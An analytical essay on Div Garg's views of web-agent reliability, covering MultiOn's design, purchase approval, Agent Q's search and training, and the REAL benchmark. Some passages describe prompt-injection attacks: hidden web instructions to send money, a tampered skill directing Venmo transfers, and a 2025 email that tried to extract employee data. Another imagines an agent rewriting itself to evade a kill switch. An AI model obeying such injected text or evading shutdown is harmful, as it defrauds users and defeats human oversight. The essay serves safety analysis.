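# Div Garg on the reliability of web agents and human oversight, 2023 to 2026

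## 2023 to early 2024: MultiOn's browser agent and approval before purchases

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites as a person would, by reading pages, clicking, typing and moving between pages. If a user asks for a flight, a web agent opens a travel site and tries to book one, while a chatbot returns text about flights. At each step, the agent reads the screen, chooses an action and performs it. The whole sequence, from the user's request to the end of the attempt, is called a trajectory. Developers commonly measure web agents by success rate, the share of attempts in which the whole task ends in the correct state. An agent that fills in nine fields correctly but puts the wrong date in the tenth has therefore failed.

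Div Garg was a doctoral student in AI at Stanford when he founded MultiOn with Omar Shaya, a business student there. MultiOn was one of the first companies to build web agents for consumers. Its first limited release, a browser extension, came in January 2023, according to *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant* (Krishnan, 2024), an article on an investor's blog. Garg left his PhD for the company (he has described this both as dropping out and as going on leave) and later founded AGI, Inc., which builds agents for phones and computers. Most of the public information about the early agent comes from interviews he gave while raising money and recruiting users.

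### One request through the agent

The most detailed early account is The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON*, a podcast interview from 13 July 2023. Garg said MultiOn could already handle requests such as one for a flight to Venice from a given airport on a given date. The system divided the work among three parts.

A browser represents a travel site as a huge tree of elements, called the document object model (DOM), most of them irrelevant to booking a flight. MultiOn's representation module reduced this tree to a compact text in which each element had an ID. The module had begun as hand-written rules, and the company was moving to a model that combined the DOM with a screenshot.

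The text and the user's request then went to the planner, GPT-4 or a similar language model. The planner broke the request into parts, wrote a short piece of reasoning and chose the next action, such as entering the departure airport. This alternation of reasoning and acting follows a research method called ReAct.

The third part, the action module, carried out the choice. The planner wrote commands in a small language of MultiOn's own, roughly of the form "type Venice into element 14", rather than in JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside web pages. Software checked each command before translating it into events on the page. The representation module then read the changed page, and the next step began. Garg said the agent generalised better with this language than with ordinary code. There is also a safety argument for it, since a small vocabulary of permitted commands is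 much easier to inspect than a free-form program.

The agent reread the page at every step, so a person could step in and help. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had asked it to add a colleague to a project on GitHub. It found the colleague in the search results but did not select him, which it had to do before it could use the invite button. Labenz clicked the name himself and the agent carried on. The agent could also stop and ask the user to log in somewhere or solve a CAPTCHA. It ran as an extension in the user's own browser, so it had access from the start to every account the user was logged in to. This avoided much of the trouble with passwords, but it also meant that a mistaken action would happen in a real account.

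### Variance, and the comparison with driving

Garg put the problem of variance first. The same request, made ten times, could produce slightly different behaviour, so a user could not know in advance what the agent would do. He thought this had to be solved before the agent could be given to everyone. Later, as head of AGI, Inc., he still described unpredictable behaviour to TechTarget as a major obstacle to trust, along with security and permissions.

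Variance also weakens Garg's proposal for how users would come to trust the agent. A user would watch it order a burger the first time, correct its mistakes, repeat this two or three times, and then leave it to run in the background. But an agent that fails three times in ten will still complete three runs in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so a few good runs show that it can do the task but are poor evidence that it will succeed the next time.

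Garg, who had worked in Uber's self-driving division, compared the reliability a web agent needs with what a self-driving car needs. An error in driving can kill someone, so he said a car must be about 99.999% accurate. That rate allows one failure in 100,000, although he did not say whether he was counting trips, miles or decisions. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 trials without a failure. He argued that the stakes are far lower for consumers on the web, where an agent might send a wrong message or make a slightly wrong purchase, and many such errors can be undone. He considered the risk higher in enterprises and gave that as his reason for not starting there.

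MultiOn also blocked banking websites and others it considered risky. It kept the product in a closed beta, although Garg pointed out that it could have released the extension to everyone through Chrome's store. He planned to launch at Stanford before a wider release because an error by such a general agent could set off "a very massive chain reaction" that the company might not stop in time. Four days later, in a report on assistants meant to work without close supervision, Carrier Management (2023) quoted him on a larger ambition, "your personal AI friend".

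Consumer and enterprise uses soon overlapped. In the July interview, Garg said he used the agent himself to send contracts through DocuSign, a document-signing service. By late February 2024, he told Cerebral Valley, a newsletter about AI start-ups, that sending non-disclosure agreements this way was among the most popular business uses. Sending a legal document to the wrong person is not a low-stakes error. (The Cerebral Valley interview is undated, but the newsletter's *Week of Feb 26th* announced it as newly live alongside the release of Mistral Large, which dates it to 2024.)

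Even his consumer examples support his claim unevenly. Most shops take back a wrong purchase, though returning it takes time and postage. A customer can't return a burger, but the loss is small, and whether a flight is refundable depends on the fare. Garg's remedy for a wrong message was to apologise and blame the agent, which he thought people would find funny. That may well mend the relationship, but it can't undo the disclosure if the message contained a salary or a diagnosis.

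MultiOn let users write "skills", plain-language instructions for the agent to follow on a given site, and planned a directory where people could share them. Labenz raised a worse case, in which someone edited a skill so that, halfway through, it told the agent to send all the user's money to a stranger on Venmo. The user might already be logged in, and Labenz observed that such transfers are hard to undo. Garg called it a very good point and suggested protecting skills from editing, or letting people change only the skills they used themselves. Those measures would make the theft less likely but would not make the transfer reversible. "Consumer" therefore looks too broad a category to support the argument, since the same person may ask an agent both to fill a shopping cart, which is easy to undo, and to pay someone.

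### Approval at the checkout

In MultiOn's product, Garg singled out payment as the action that required the user's approval. He conceded that an agent could book the wrong flight and register the task as complete. Labenz had seen a similar problem when he asked the agent for the addresses of his three most-liked LinkedIn posts. It reached his feed but returned no addresses, and he couldn't tell whether it had counted that as success. MultiOn was experimenting with a critic, a second model that checks actions against the user's request. Garg's other remedy was to have the agent ask the user.

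Garg said in July 2023 that the agent would do all the reversible work alone. It would search, compare, put an item in the cart or take a flight booking as far as the checkout. Before pressing the buy button, it would stop, offer a screenshot of what it had found, and ask whether the user wanted that flight or a different one. It would pay only if the user said yes. If the agent was running in the background, the user would get the question as a phone notification.

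He told Cerebral Valley much the same in February 2024, but now described the approval step as a feature of the existing product. If a user asked for a $1,000 flight from San Francisco to New York, MultiOn did not want the agent to book it without confirmation. The agent would take the user to the checkout, state what it had put in the cart and ask whether to proceed. Garg said this helped a lot to build trust, because users had explicitly authorised what the agent did. He gave no figures on how many wrong purchases the approval step caught.

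The design is sensible, and it makes the variance problem less serious, since the user can quickly reject an odd choice of flight. How many mistakes the user catches depends on what the agent shows them. A screenshot of the airline's checkout page exposes a wrong date even when the agent has misread the request, but a summary written by the same model may repeat the mistake. Garg also said the system would "usually" ask for verification, which is weaker than a rule that it always ask.

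Approval before payment also leaves out actions that cost no money. In January 2024 Garg suggested that Labenz try a prompt telling the agent to read Labenz's recent tweets, look up AI news and post up to five new tweets on his account. The prompt didn't tell the agent to show him a draft. The agent posted, about 5,000 people saw the result, and Labenz thought the tweet was below his usual standard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a later paper, lists five roles a user can have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Labenz was a collaborator when he clicked on his colleague's name, and he would have been an approver at the checkout. With the tweets he was close to an observer, although a public post is harder to take back than most purchases.

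### Prompt injection and the means of stopping an agent

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text on a page or in a message to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions. This works because a language model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, and may treat either as a command. In July 2023 Garg said this worried him more than malicious skills did. His example was a website with a hidden instruction to send money to a crypto wallet.

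His defence at that point was the command language. MultiOn's software checked each command before running it, and he said this could establish that the command contained nothing malicious. That claim seems too strong. Such a check can reject commands outside the permitted set, but it is much less able to catch a permitted command that serves an attacker, because "click element 31" looks the same whether the user or the attacker wants the button clicked. Detecting the difference requires some judgement about what the user wanted.

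In January 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg*, Garg described a verification step, possibly another call to GPT-4, that would check whether an action was harmful and whether it was correct before the agent executed it. MultiOn had also built classifiers to detect injected text, though he had seen no actual attacks. He admitted that the company had not built many guardrails yet, "because we wanted to make it work first".

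A month or so later he told Cerebral Valley that MultiOn had not seen "much" of it yet, and that a security expert the company had allowed to attack its system had found certain issues, which it was working to fix. In early 2025, in Cerebral Valley's *AGI, Inc*, he described a website with instructions for an agent to send money and said he had seen this happen at MultiOn. MultiOn's *EOY Team and Business Updates* (2024) had already announced his departure. He did not say when it happened, whether a criminal or a tester was responsible, or whether anyone lost money, so the remark establishes that the agent was exposed but little about the damage.

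Later evidence supports the worry more than the defence. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reproduces a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported to the company. The attack was an email full of ordinary office tasks, with a passage claiming that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and submit them elsewhere. It looked nothing like a crude demand for cryptocurrency. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted in August by Willison (2025), held that no agentic system was secure against such attacks. A pause before payment would help protect the user's money, provided the user read the request, but it would not protect the employee's details, because no purchase takes place.

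In July 2023 Garg called for a kill switch, a mechanism that prevents an agent from taking any further action. He said a rough form already existed, since an agent that runs out of its OpenAI budget loses its language model and stops. But the budget may run out too late, because an agent can send a payment in a single step. Garg wanted more explicit controls, such as deliberately cutting the connection to the model, and perhaps safeguards in hardware. He also held that an agent should not be able to modify its own source code, which could let it get around a kill switch. In his example, an agent that lost access to GPT-4 might rewrite itself to use a rival model, with a key it found on the internet.

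### The three-month forecast

In July 2023, Garg said MultiOn was "mostly there" on simple tasks and should be able to let non-technical people try the agent in about three months. He was more cautious about complex tasks such as booking a week in Italy, which he said was still far away because it took reasoning over perhaps twenty steps or more, and GPT-4 could not manage that.

Garg's three-month timeline ended in mid-October. In November, according to Krishnan, more than 30,000 people were on the waiting list for the next launch. In January 2024 Garg told The Cognitive Revolution that the product was still in a private beta and that many people had not been able to try it. He thought it was very good at short jobs on a single website, such as putting five books in an Amazon cart or ordering from DoorDash. Labenz, who had also expected useful agents by about October, said they were not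 working as well as he had thought they would.

Shaya told Krishnan that the product was late because the company was taking care over safety and privacy, since MultiOn's AI took actions and did not just generate text. Garg's list of priorities that January suggests the delay was at least partly because the agent was not good enough, since it included reliability and consistency, which he had named as the main problem six months before. By late February anyone could download the extension, and Cerebral Valley reported that more than 10,000 people were in the beta, with thousands still waiting. Even if the beta counts as a launch, it came about four months later than forecast. Garg still wanted the agent to stop and ask before it bought a plane ticket. He still held that view on 3 December 2024, when he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Evolution of AI Agents* that an agent should not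 be fully autonomous.

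## 2024: Why long tasks fail, and what planning and self-correction add

In 2023, Garg said that GPT-4 had trouble with tasks of twenty or more steps, and that agents could also fail much sooner. Agents such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source projects from that spring, drifted away from the user's objective and could not get back to it after a mistake. He called this "task divergence" in his July interview with The Cognitive Revolution. MultiOn addressed it partly with a line in the prompt that told the agent to come as close as it could to the original objective and never give up.

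Persistence helps an agent only if it knows it has made a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An instruction never to give up would not have helped, because the agent thought it had asked the right person.

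MultiOn's experimental critic addressed this problem better. It checked both single actions and whether the whole task was complete, and it sent corrections to the planner. Garg said he had found this kind of check pretty reliable in practice, and that Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, used something similar. He gave no error rate. A critic can also share the planner's misunderstanding, especially if both are the same model.

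### Several causes at once

On The Cognitive Revolution in January 2024, Labenz asked Garg whether agents failed because small errors compounded or because their training data did not show them how to do tasks. Garg said it was "a combination of everything", but he mostly blamed training. He said the models had not learned in the environments where they now had to act, so they could choose an action that looked sensible without understanding how the site worked. He compared this to using the control panel of Amazon's cloud service, which still confused him after perhaps a thousand visits.

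Garg thought agents that could learn a new site by trying things, as people do, would go from 90% or 95% reliability to nearly 100%. He cited no test for the starting figure. When MultiOn's researchers tested GPT-4o on restaurant bookings later that year, it succeeded 62.6% of the time.

Long tasks could also fail when the prompt contained too many notes about the user or other loose information, which led the model to choose worse actions. MultiOn kept its average prompt to about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and let the agent store information in external memory and fetch it when needed.

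Later evidence supports his diagnosis more than it supports memory as a general cure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that web agents' success rates fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history that still contained the relevant information. But Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) found in *Beyond pass@1* that adding a simple memory system to ten open models improved none of them on long tasks.

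Tasks that involved more than one website were even harder. Garg's example was an agent that finds the next event in Google Calendar and orders an Uber to it. The agent has to carry the address from one site to the other, and Uber will accept the address even if it is wrong.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Garg gave no figures for compounding in that answer, but a simple model can illustrate its effect. Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the task. A task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent completes 20 steps about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. To complete 500 steps 90% of the time, it needs about 99.98% per step, or one error in roughly 4,700 steps.

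Self-correction helps by reducing uncorrected errors. If an agent catches and repairs 80% of its mistakes, a 5% per-step error rate falls to 1%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to about 82%. This assumes that every repair works and that the critic never causes the planner to abandon a correct action.

Wang and colleagues used Claude, an AI model, to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents recover from their errors. It does show that noticing a mistake is not enough to fix it, and that a critic would often have had evidence to find.

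The formula also implies that a small gain in single-step accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange it to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing from about 69 to about 693.

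However, real steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half its runs contained a mistake. The researchers then put wrong totals into the models' histories. The more errors a model's history contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. They found the same effect on more realistic tests, including WebShop, a simulated online shop.

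This effect makes recovery harder, because an agent that has gone wrong is more likely to go wrong again. The 82% above is therefore probably too high for a model that behaves this way. The effect can't reduce the chance of a flawless run, since it begins only after the first mistake. In other respects, pⁿ underestimates the chance of success, because an agent can open the wrong menu, close it and lose nothing.

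Task length matters more for some kinds of work than others. Khanal and colleagues ran 396 tasks in 23,392 attempts and gave credit for partly finished work. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, a difference that a single error rate per step would not predict.

Newer models have also weakened the case for Garg's twenty-step limit. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models stopped repeating their past errors when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, could carry out 2,176 lookups and additions in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These results show that twenty steps are not a barrier in themselves, although each step in the test was simple and spelled out in advance, which is rarely true of a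 holiday booking.

### The 500-step run

In late February 2024, Garg told Cerebral Valley that MultiOn had run for 500 individual steps that week "without any issues". He was discussing tasks that span several sites, such as finding 50 LinkedIn profiles, saving them to a database and drafting an email to each person.

One such run, like a few successful burger orders, is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, and Garg did not say how many attempts the company had made. An agent with 99.4% accuracy per step would finish about 5% of its 500-step runs, and half its runs would contain an error by about step 116.

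"Without any issues" may also have meant only that the agent kept running. An agent can do that for hundreds of steps and still produce the wrong result, as the one waiting for Alex Turner nearly did. If the task was to process 50 profiles, it consisted of 50 similar short jobs, and a mistake on one need not have affected the others. That would be useful work, but much easier than completing 500 steps that all depend on one another.

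### How Agent Q searches and learns

MultiOn published its most detailed answer to these problems in August 2024, in a paper with Stanford co-written by Garg. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) combined planning, a critic, search and further training. In *The Advent of AGI*, a 2025 Stanford lecture, Garg explained the method with the example of a request to book a restaurant table for two through OpenTable for 7 p.m. on 14 August 2024.

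The agent first writes a plan. Then, at each step, it writes a short thought, a command such as a click, and an explanation of what it did. Its prompt keeps all these notes but only the current web page, because one page's code can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The model proposes several possible actions at each page. For the restaurant request, it might open the date selector, set the number of people, type the restaurant's name into the search bar or return to the homepage. The critic, which is the same base model with a different prompt, picks the most useful action. The system removes that action from the list and runs the critic again on the rest until all the actions are ranked.

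A method called Monte Carlo tree search decides which proposals to explore. Each page, together with the actions that led to it, is a point in a tree, and each action is a branch. The search chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · √( ln N(h) / (1 + N(h′)) )

h is the current point and h′ is the point that action a leads to. Q is the estimated chance that the action leads to success, N counts how often the search has visited a point, and c sets how strongly the search favours less-visited branches. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a page ten times. It has tried one link eight times, with an average result of 0.5, and another twice, with an average of 0.3. The scores are about 1.01 and 1.18, so the search tries the second link next, even though the first has the higher average.

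From the chosen point, the agent continues until the attempt ends. The system scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0, then updates the average score for every action on the path. Successes are too rare to guide a long search on their own, so the estimate Q combines this average with the critic's ranking.

In Garg's example, the agent goes to the homepage by mistake, backtracks and finds the restaurant. It then picks the wrong date, backtracks again, chooses the right date, selects the seating and completes the reservation. Garg described the agent as recognising its errors. The algorithm does not strictly need that, because a low ranking from the critic or a failed attempt also steers the search to another branch. Backtracking also removes the abandoned branch from the agent's history, so the model's input no longer includes a mistake it might otherwise repeat.

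(An illustration in the paper happens to contain this kind of error. The user asks for a table for two on 17 June, and the agent plans one for four on 22 May. It is probably a slip in preparing the figure, but it is just what a critic ought to catch.)

The search also produces training data. Where two actions from the same page have clearly different values, the system stores them as a good and a bad choice. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the model by minimising

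−log σ( β · [ log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad)) ] )

π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an action, and π₀ is the probability the model gave it when it collected the data. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls the strength of the comparison. Training therefore makes the good action more likely relative to the bad one. Because the pairs come from individual pages, the model can learn that the date was the mistake, and not merely that the booking failed.

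### Results on WebShop and OpenTable

On WebShop, the agent had to find a product that exactly matched a description. The researchers trained on 11,000 tasks and kept 1,087 for testing. Their starting model, xLAM, succeeded 28.6% of the time. DPO on whole attempts raised this to 40.6% according to the paper's text, though a chart caption gives 37.5%. The DPO-trained agent still tended to choose a product from the first page of results. Adding search to the original model without further training raised its success rate to 48.4%. Combining search with Agent Q's training raised it to 50.5%, just above the human average of 50.0%.

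Bookings on OpenTable, a live site, took 13.9 steps on average, compared with 6.8 for WebShop. xLAM failed every booking attempt, so the researchers switched to Meta's Llama 3 70B.

| System on OpenTable | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, no further training | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o, no further training | 62.6% |
| Llama after training on 600 of its own successes | 67.2% |
| The same, with DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
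| Agent Q training without the critic | 75.2% |
| Full Agent Q training | 81.7% |
| Llama trained on its successes, with search at run time | 84.3% |
| Full Agent Q training, with search at run time | 95.4% |

The simplest technique, training on 600 successful attempts, produced the largest gain, 48.6 percentage points. Agent Q's training added another 14.5 points, 6.5 of them from the critic, and search at run time added 13.7. This supports Garg's view that the models mainly lacked experience of the environment. Planning and self-correction mattered most in turning a mediocre agent into a good one.

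GPT-4-V, a model that can read screenshots, judged whether each booking had succeeded. It checked the date and time, the party size, the user's details and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation. The researchers compared its judgments with people's but gave no error rate. Because only 4.6% of attempts were marked as failures, even a few wrong judgments in a hundred could change that figure substantially. GPT-4-V's judgments also served as rewards during training, so the agent may have learned to do things that GPT-4-V wrongly counted as success.

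### Garg's change of mind on reinforcement learning

Agent Q used a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from the rewards its actions earn. In January 2024 Garg had told The Cognitive Revolution, "I don't think RL will help language models that much", but he expected it to help agents a lot, because they have long processes to explore and improve. Labenz recalled that OpenAI had tried RL on an early web agent and failed because the agent succeeded too rarely to learn anything. Garg replied that a model should first reach perhaps 90% by other means. Agent Q worked from a much lower starting point, Llama's 18.6%, but it still needed some successes to train on. xLAM scored zero, so it provided none.

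By early 2025 he credited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with being the first to show that reinforcement learning works with large language models at scale, though OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model trained this way, some months earlier. He told Cerebral Valley that it was a fundamental breakthrough, a clear reversal of his earlier view of language models. His forecast for agents held up better, but his distinction between agents and language models did not, since the reasoning models that did best on Sinha and colleagues' long task were language models trained with reinforcement learning.

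### From one booking site to everyday use

The 95.4% figure comes from one website in 2024, using requests that a program assembled from restaurant names, dates and user details. It does not carry over to other sites, and the same method got only 50.5% on WebShop. Garg said in his lecture that further training could bring a single task close to 99.9%, but that doing this for each of millions of websites was hard.

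The 95.4% success rate also does not carry over to longer tasks. If the steps were independent, 95.4% over 13.9 steps would mean a success rate of about 99.66% per step. At that rate, the agent would complete a 100-step task 71% of the time and a 500-step task only 18% of the time.

Search also makes each booking more expensive. In January 2024, Garg said MultiOn cost at most ten cents a step, and he hoped to reduce that to two or three cents. If a search made ten full attempts at a 14-step dinner reservation, it would cost up to $14 at the higher price.

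More seriously, backtracking requires reversible actions. An agent can reopen a date selector, but it can't unsend an email by returning to the previous page. Putta and colleagues warn that the search may make many mistakes that are hard to reverse, particularly in email, payments and official filings, and that this restricts the sites where anyone can safely use Agent Q. They suggest additional safety critics, human involvement in training and perhaps a different search method for live sites.

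*WebOperator* (2025), a later system for searching over web pages, deals with the problem more directly. It treats scrolling and buttons such as "back" as safe, and checks for the kinds of request that usually change data on a website's server. After an irreversible action, it rules out returning to any earlier page and starts a new search from the current one. This stops the agent from relying on a way back that no longer exists, but it doesn't undo the action.

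An agent that can go back may still repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, but that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. For example, an agent that has misread the date in the user's request needs to reread the request, and reopening the calendar won't help.

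In January 2024 Garg sensibly proposed letting agents practise reversible work on live sites, such as gathering information, and stopping them before they placed an order. The OpenTable experiment went beyond that limit, because an attempt counted as a success only if the agent clicked to complete the reservation. Garg said in the lecture that his team had run thousands of bots on the site, then revised that to something more like hundreds of thousands. He did not say what happened to the tables they booked. A restaurant can release a table if someone cancels in time, but until then it can't offer it to anyone else.

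## 2025: Measuring reliability and the cost of the last few percent

MultiOn spent 2024 mostly on tools for developers and businesses. In early 2025, Garg's new company, AGI, Inc., released a set of copied websites where agents can carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant table without making real reservations. Garg told Cerebral Valley that AGI, Inc. would work out what makes agents reliable enough for regular use. He said most people who had tried agents were disappointed and that even OpenAI's web agent, Operator, was still "more of a toy".

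When asked what held agents back, Garg named evaluations first. He called agents "stochastic black boxes", meaning that they are partly random and opaque, and said that nobody could trust them without a lot of good tests. He had described the same variance problem in 2023, and now he proposed to measure it.

### From 95% to 99%

Garg said in the same interview that going from 95% to 99% reliability was the most expensive and time-consuming part of building an agent, and that each decimal place after that was exponentially harder.

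Someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see a failure roughly every two days at a 95% success rate, every ten days at 99% and every hundred days at 99.9%.

The two halves of his claim are not quite consistent. If each further decimal costs much more than the last, the step from 95% to 99% can't be the most expensive. He may have meant that it is the most expensive step a company must take before it has a product. He gave no costs, but the relative cost of finding failures is easy to work out. A developer who wants ten failures to study has to run about 200 tasks at 95%, 1,000 at 99% and 10,000 at 99.9%. The cost of finding failures therefore rises tenfold from 99% to 99.9%, and tenfold again for the next decimal. It is unknown whether the cost of fixing them rises as fast.

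### The REAL benchmark

In *REAL* (2025), Garg, Caples and colleagues copied 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Airbnb, Uber, Gmail and OpenTable. They kept the prices, availability and date constant so that every agent faced the same task. Agents start logged in and meet no CAPTCHAs.

The benchmark has 112 tasks. One asks the agent to rebook the last place the user stayed in London, provided it has at least 4.5 stars, and to send the landlord a message mentioning the earlier visit. Success is checked according to the type of task:

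- For a task that changes something, such as a booking, a program compares the site's stored data before and after. Every required change must match exactly.
- For a task that asks for information, a language model marks the answer against a rubric.
- A task that asks for both must pass both checks.

Some tasks are impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, and the agent should report that it can't do them. Comparing stored data is a clear improvement on the 2024 OpenTable experiment, in which a model judged success from screenshots and could overlook a wrong date.

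GPT-4o completed 14.29% of the tasks, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, completed 34.82%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the language models, at 41.07%. OpenAI's computer-using agent completed 7.14%. Garg reported 45% for Agent-0, his company's unreleased agent, in his launch post, *Introducing REAL Bench*. People who had three minutes per task and no advance knowledge of the sites scored 96.42%.

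Garg quoted the 14% and 41% figures in his Stanford lecture that spring and said they were not good enough.

Many of the failures came from agents not checking their own work. One agent, asked to put two items in a cart, added the first, clicked the wrong button for the second and went to the checkout, although the page showed only one item in the cart. On the copy of Uber, agents opened the menu for scheduling a later ride and couldn't get back. Garg also reported that agents working from screenshots often clicked something other than what they had planned to.

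REAL has 112 tasks, which is enough to separate an agent that scores 14% from one that scores 41%, but too few to measure the last few percent. A single failure lowers the score to 99.1%, so no score can distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9%. The human score of 96.42% means four failed tasks.

### Scores since then

The later REAL results are hard to compare with the paper's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a collection of results for 44 models and agents, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 first with 74.7% and GPT-5 at 61.8%. It covers 233 test items, but not every system attempted them all. The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet has separate entries at 72% and 41%, so most of the apparent rise from 41% to 75% probably comes from different tasks or a different set-up. The newest models in the collection date from autumn 2025. Amazon's agent, Nova Act, beats other models on both versions of REAL, according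 to Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advertises "over 90% task reliability" for Nova Act, which allows almost 100 failures in 1,000 tasks.

Other tests of computer use show more progress. Claude Opus 4.8 led OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, with 83.4% on 28 May 2026, according to *Browser Agent Leaderboards, rebuilt* by Steel, which provides browsers for agents. People scored 72.36% in the original study. Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* gives the top score on WebArena, which uses self-hosted websites, and Steel also lists the leader on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live ones.

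| Test | Tasks | Leading score | Failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL, language models in the 2025 paper | 112 | 41.07% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 589 |
| WebArena | 812 | 74.3% (WebTactix) | 257 |
| OSWorld | 369 | 83.4% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 166 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 97.0% (Browser Use Cloud) | 30 |

The tests use different tasks and marking methods, so the table doesn't rank the agents. The 97% needs particular care, because Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* warns that scores on that test can depend heavily on whether people or an automatic judge marked them. Still, Garg's description of agents in early 2025 is out of date. The best agents now score in or near the range where the last few percent are the main problem, at least on tests like these.

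### The 99.9% standard and 1,000 scenarios

According to an automatic transcript of the Stanford lecture, Garg said that agents need to be "close to 99.9% reliable" if they have access to a user's payments, bank details, email or calendar. That is stricter than his position in 2023, when he argued that most consumer errors were easy to undo. It is also stricter than the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) he gave Cerebral Valley, which required actions with close to 99% accuracy and so allowed about ten times as many errors.

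A success rate counts all failures equally, whether the agent gave up on a search or paid the wrong person. An agent that abandons 5% of its tasks but never makes a wrong payment may be safer with a bank account than one that fails only once in 1,000 tasks but empties the account when it does. The standard makes more sense as a limit on harmful failures, with a looser limit on other failures.

When a member of the audience asked how to make agents ready for the real world, Garg suggested choosing perhaps 1,000 scenarios that matter in a particular field and running the agent on them all the time, either in production or in a daily simulation. How much would a perfect result prove? If an agent fails a share f of its tasks, the chance that it gets through n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at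 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, an agent's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent that is exactly 99.9% reliable has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure and a 5% chance of completing 3,000. If the agent fails once, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in all to show the same reliability.

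AGI, Inc.'s *What is REAL Bench?* has since reported such a result for the company's AGI-0 agent, which scored 99.8%, with two failures in 1,000 shopping tasks on a REAL copy. By the same reasoning, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%. If the trials were independent, the result is good evidence that the agent's success rate on that site exceeds 99%, but it does not establish a rate of 99.9%. The company also reports 97.4% for controlling phones and about 76.2% for controlling computers, so the 99.8% does not measure the agent's general reliability.

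Treating the tasks as independent is a large assumption, because a thousand tasks on one online shop share its menus and checkout, and moving one button could break hundreds of them at once. Developers also tend to fix an agent until it passes the tests they have, which makes a perfect score weaker evidence of how it will handle requests they haven't tried.

Garg's proposal works better for catching regressions, which are updates that make the agent worse. Using the same scenarios every time helps with this. A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% would be obvious, because there would be about 50 failures instead of 10, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would add only one failure on average, too few to distinguish from chance.

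### When the page doesn't load

Garg argued in the launch post that an agent that can do a task on REAL's copy of a site should be able to do it on the real site. But real sites can time out or load only partway. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) tested how agents handle such failures. They placed a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the site. The proxy could delay a page by ten seconds and show a connection error, return a server error, or hold back the code that makes buttons work.

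On REAL, an agent using GPT-4o completed 19 of the 112 tasks (17.0%) when nothing went wrong, but only 5 (4.5%) with network errors and 8 (7.1%) with server errors. The agents often declared a task impossible when a person would have reloaded the page. In 109 of the tasks, GPT-4o also clicked a pop-up offering free bitcoin.

The researchers then added an instruction to refresh the page after an error. On WebVoyager, which tested a different agent on live websites, network errors had cut the success rate from 42% to 2%, and the instruction brought it back up to 41%. On REAL the instruction made no useful difference, with the agent completing 4 tasks after network errors and 10 after server errors. So the weakness seems to lie partly in how developers build the agent around the model, and one remedy won't suit every agent.

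### Higher scores and repeated runs

Kara and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was already an old model at the time. A Princeton University team, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), tested newer ones in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

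Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. For each task they calculated outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²

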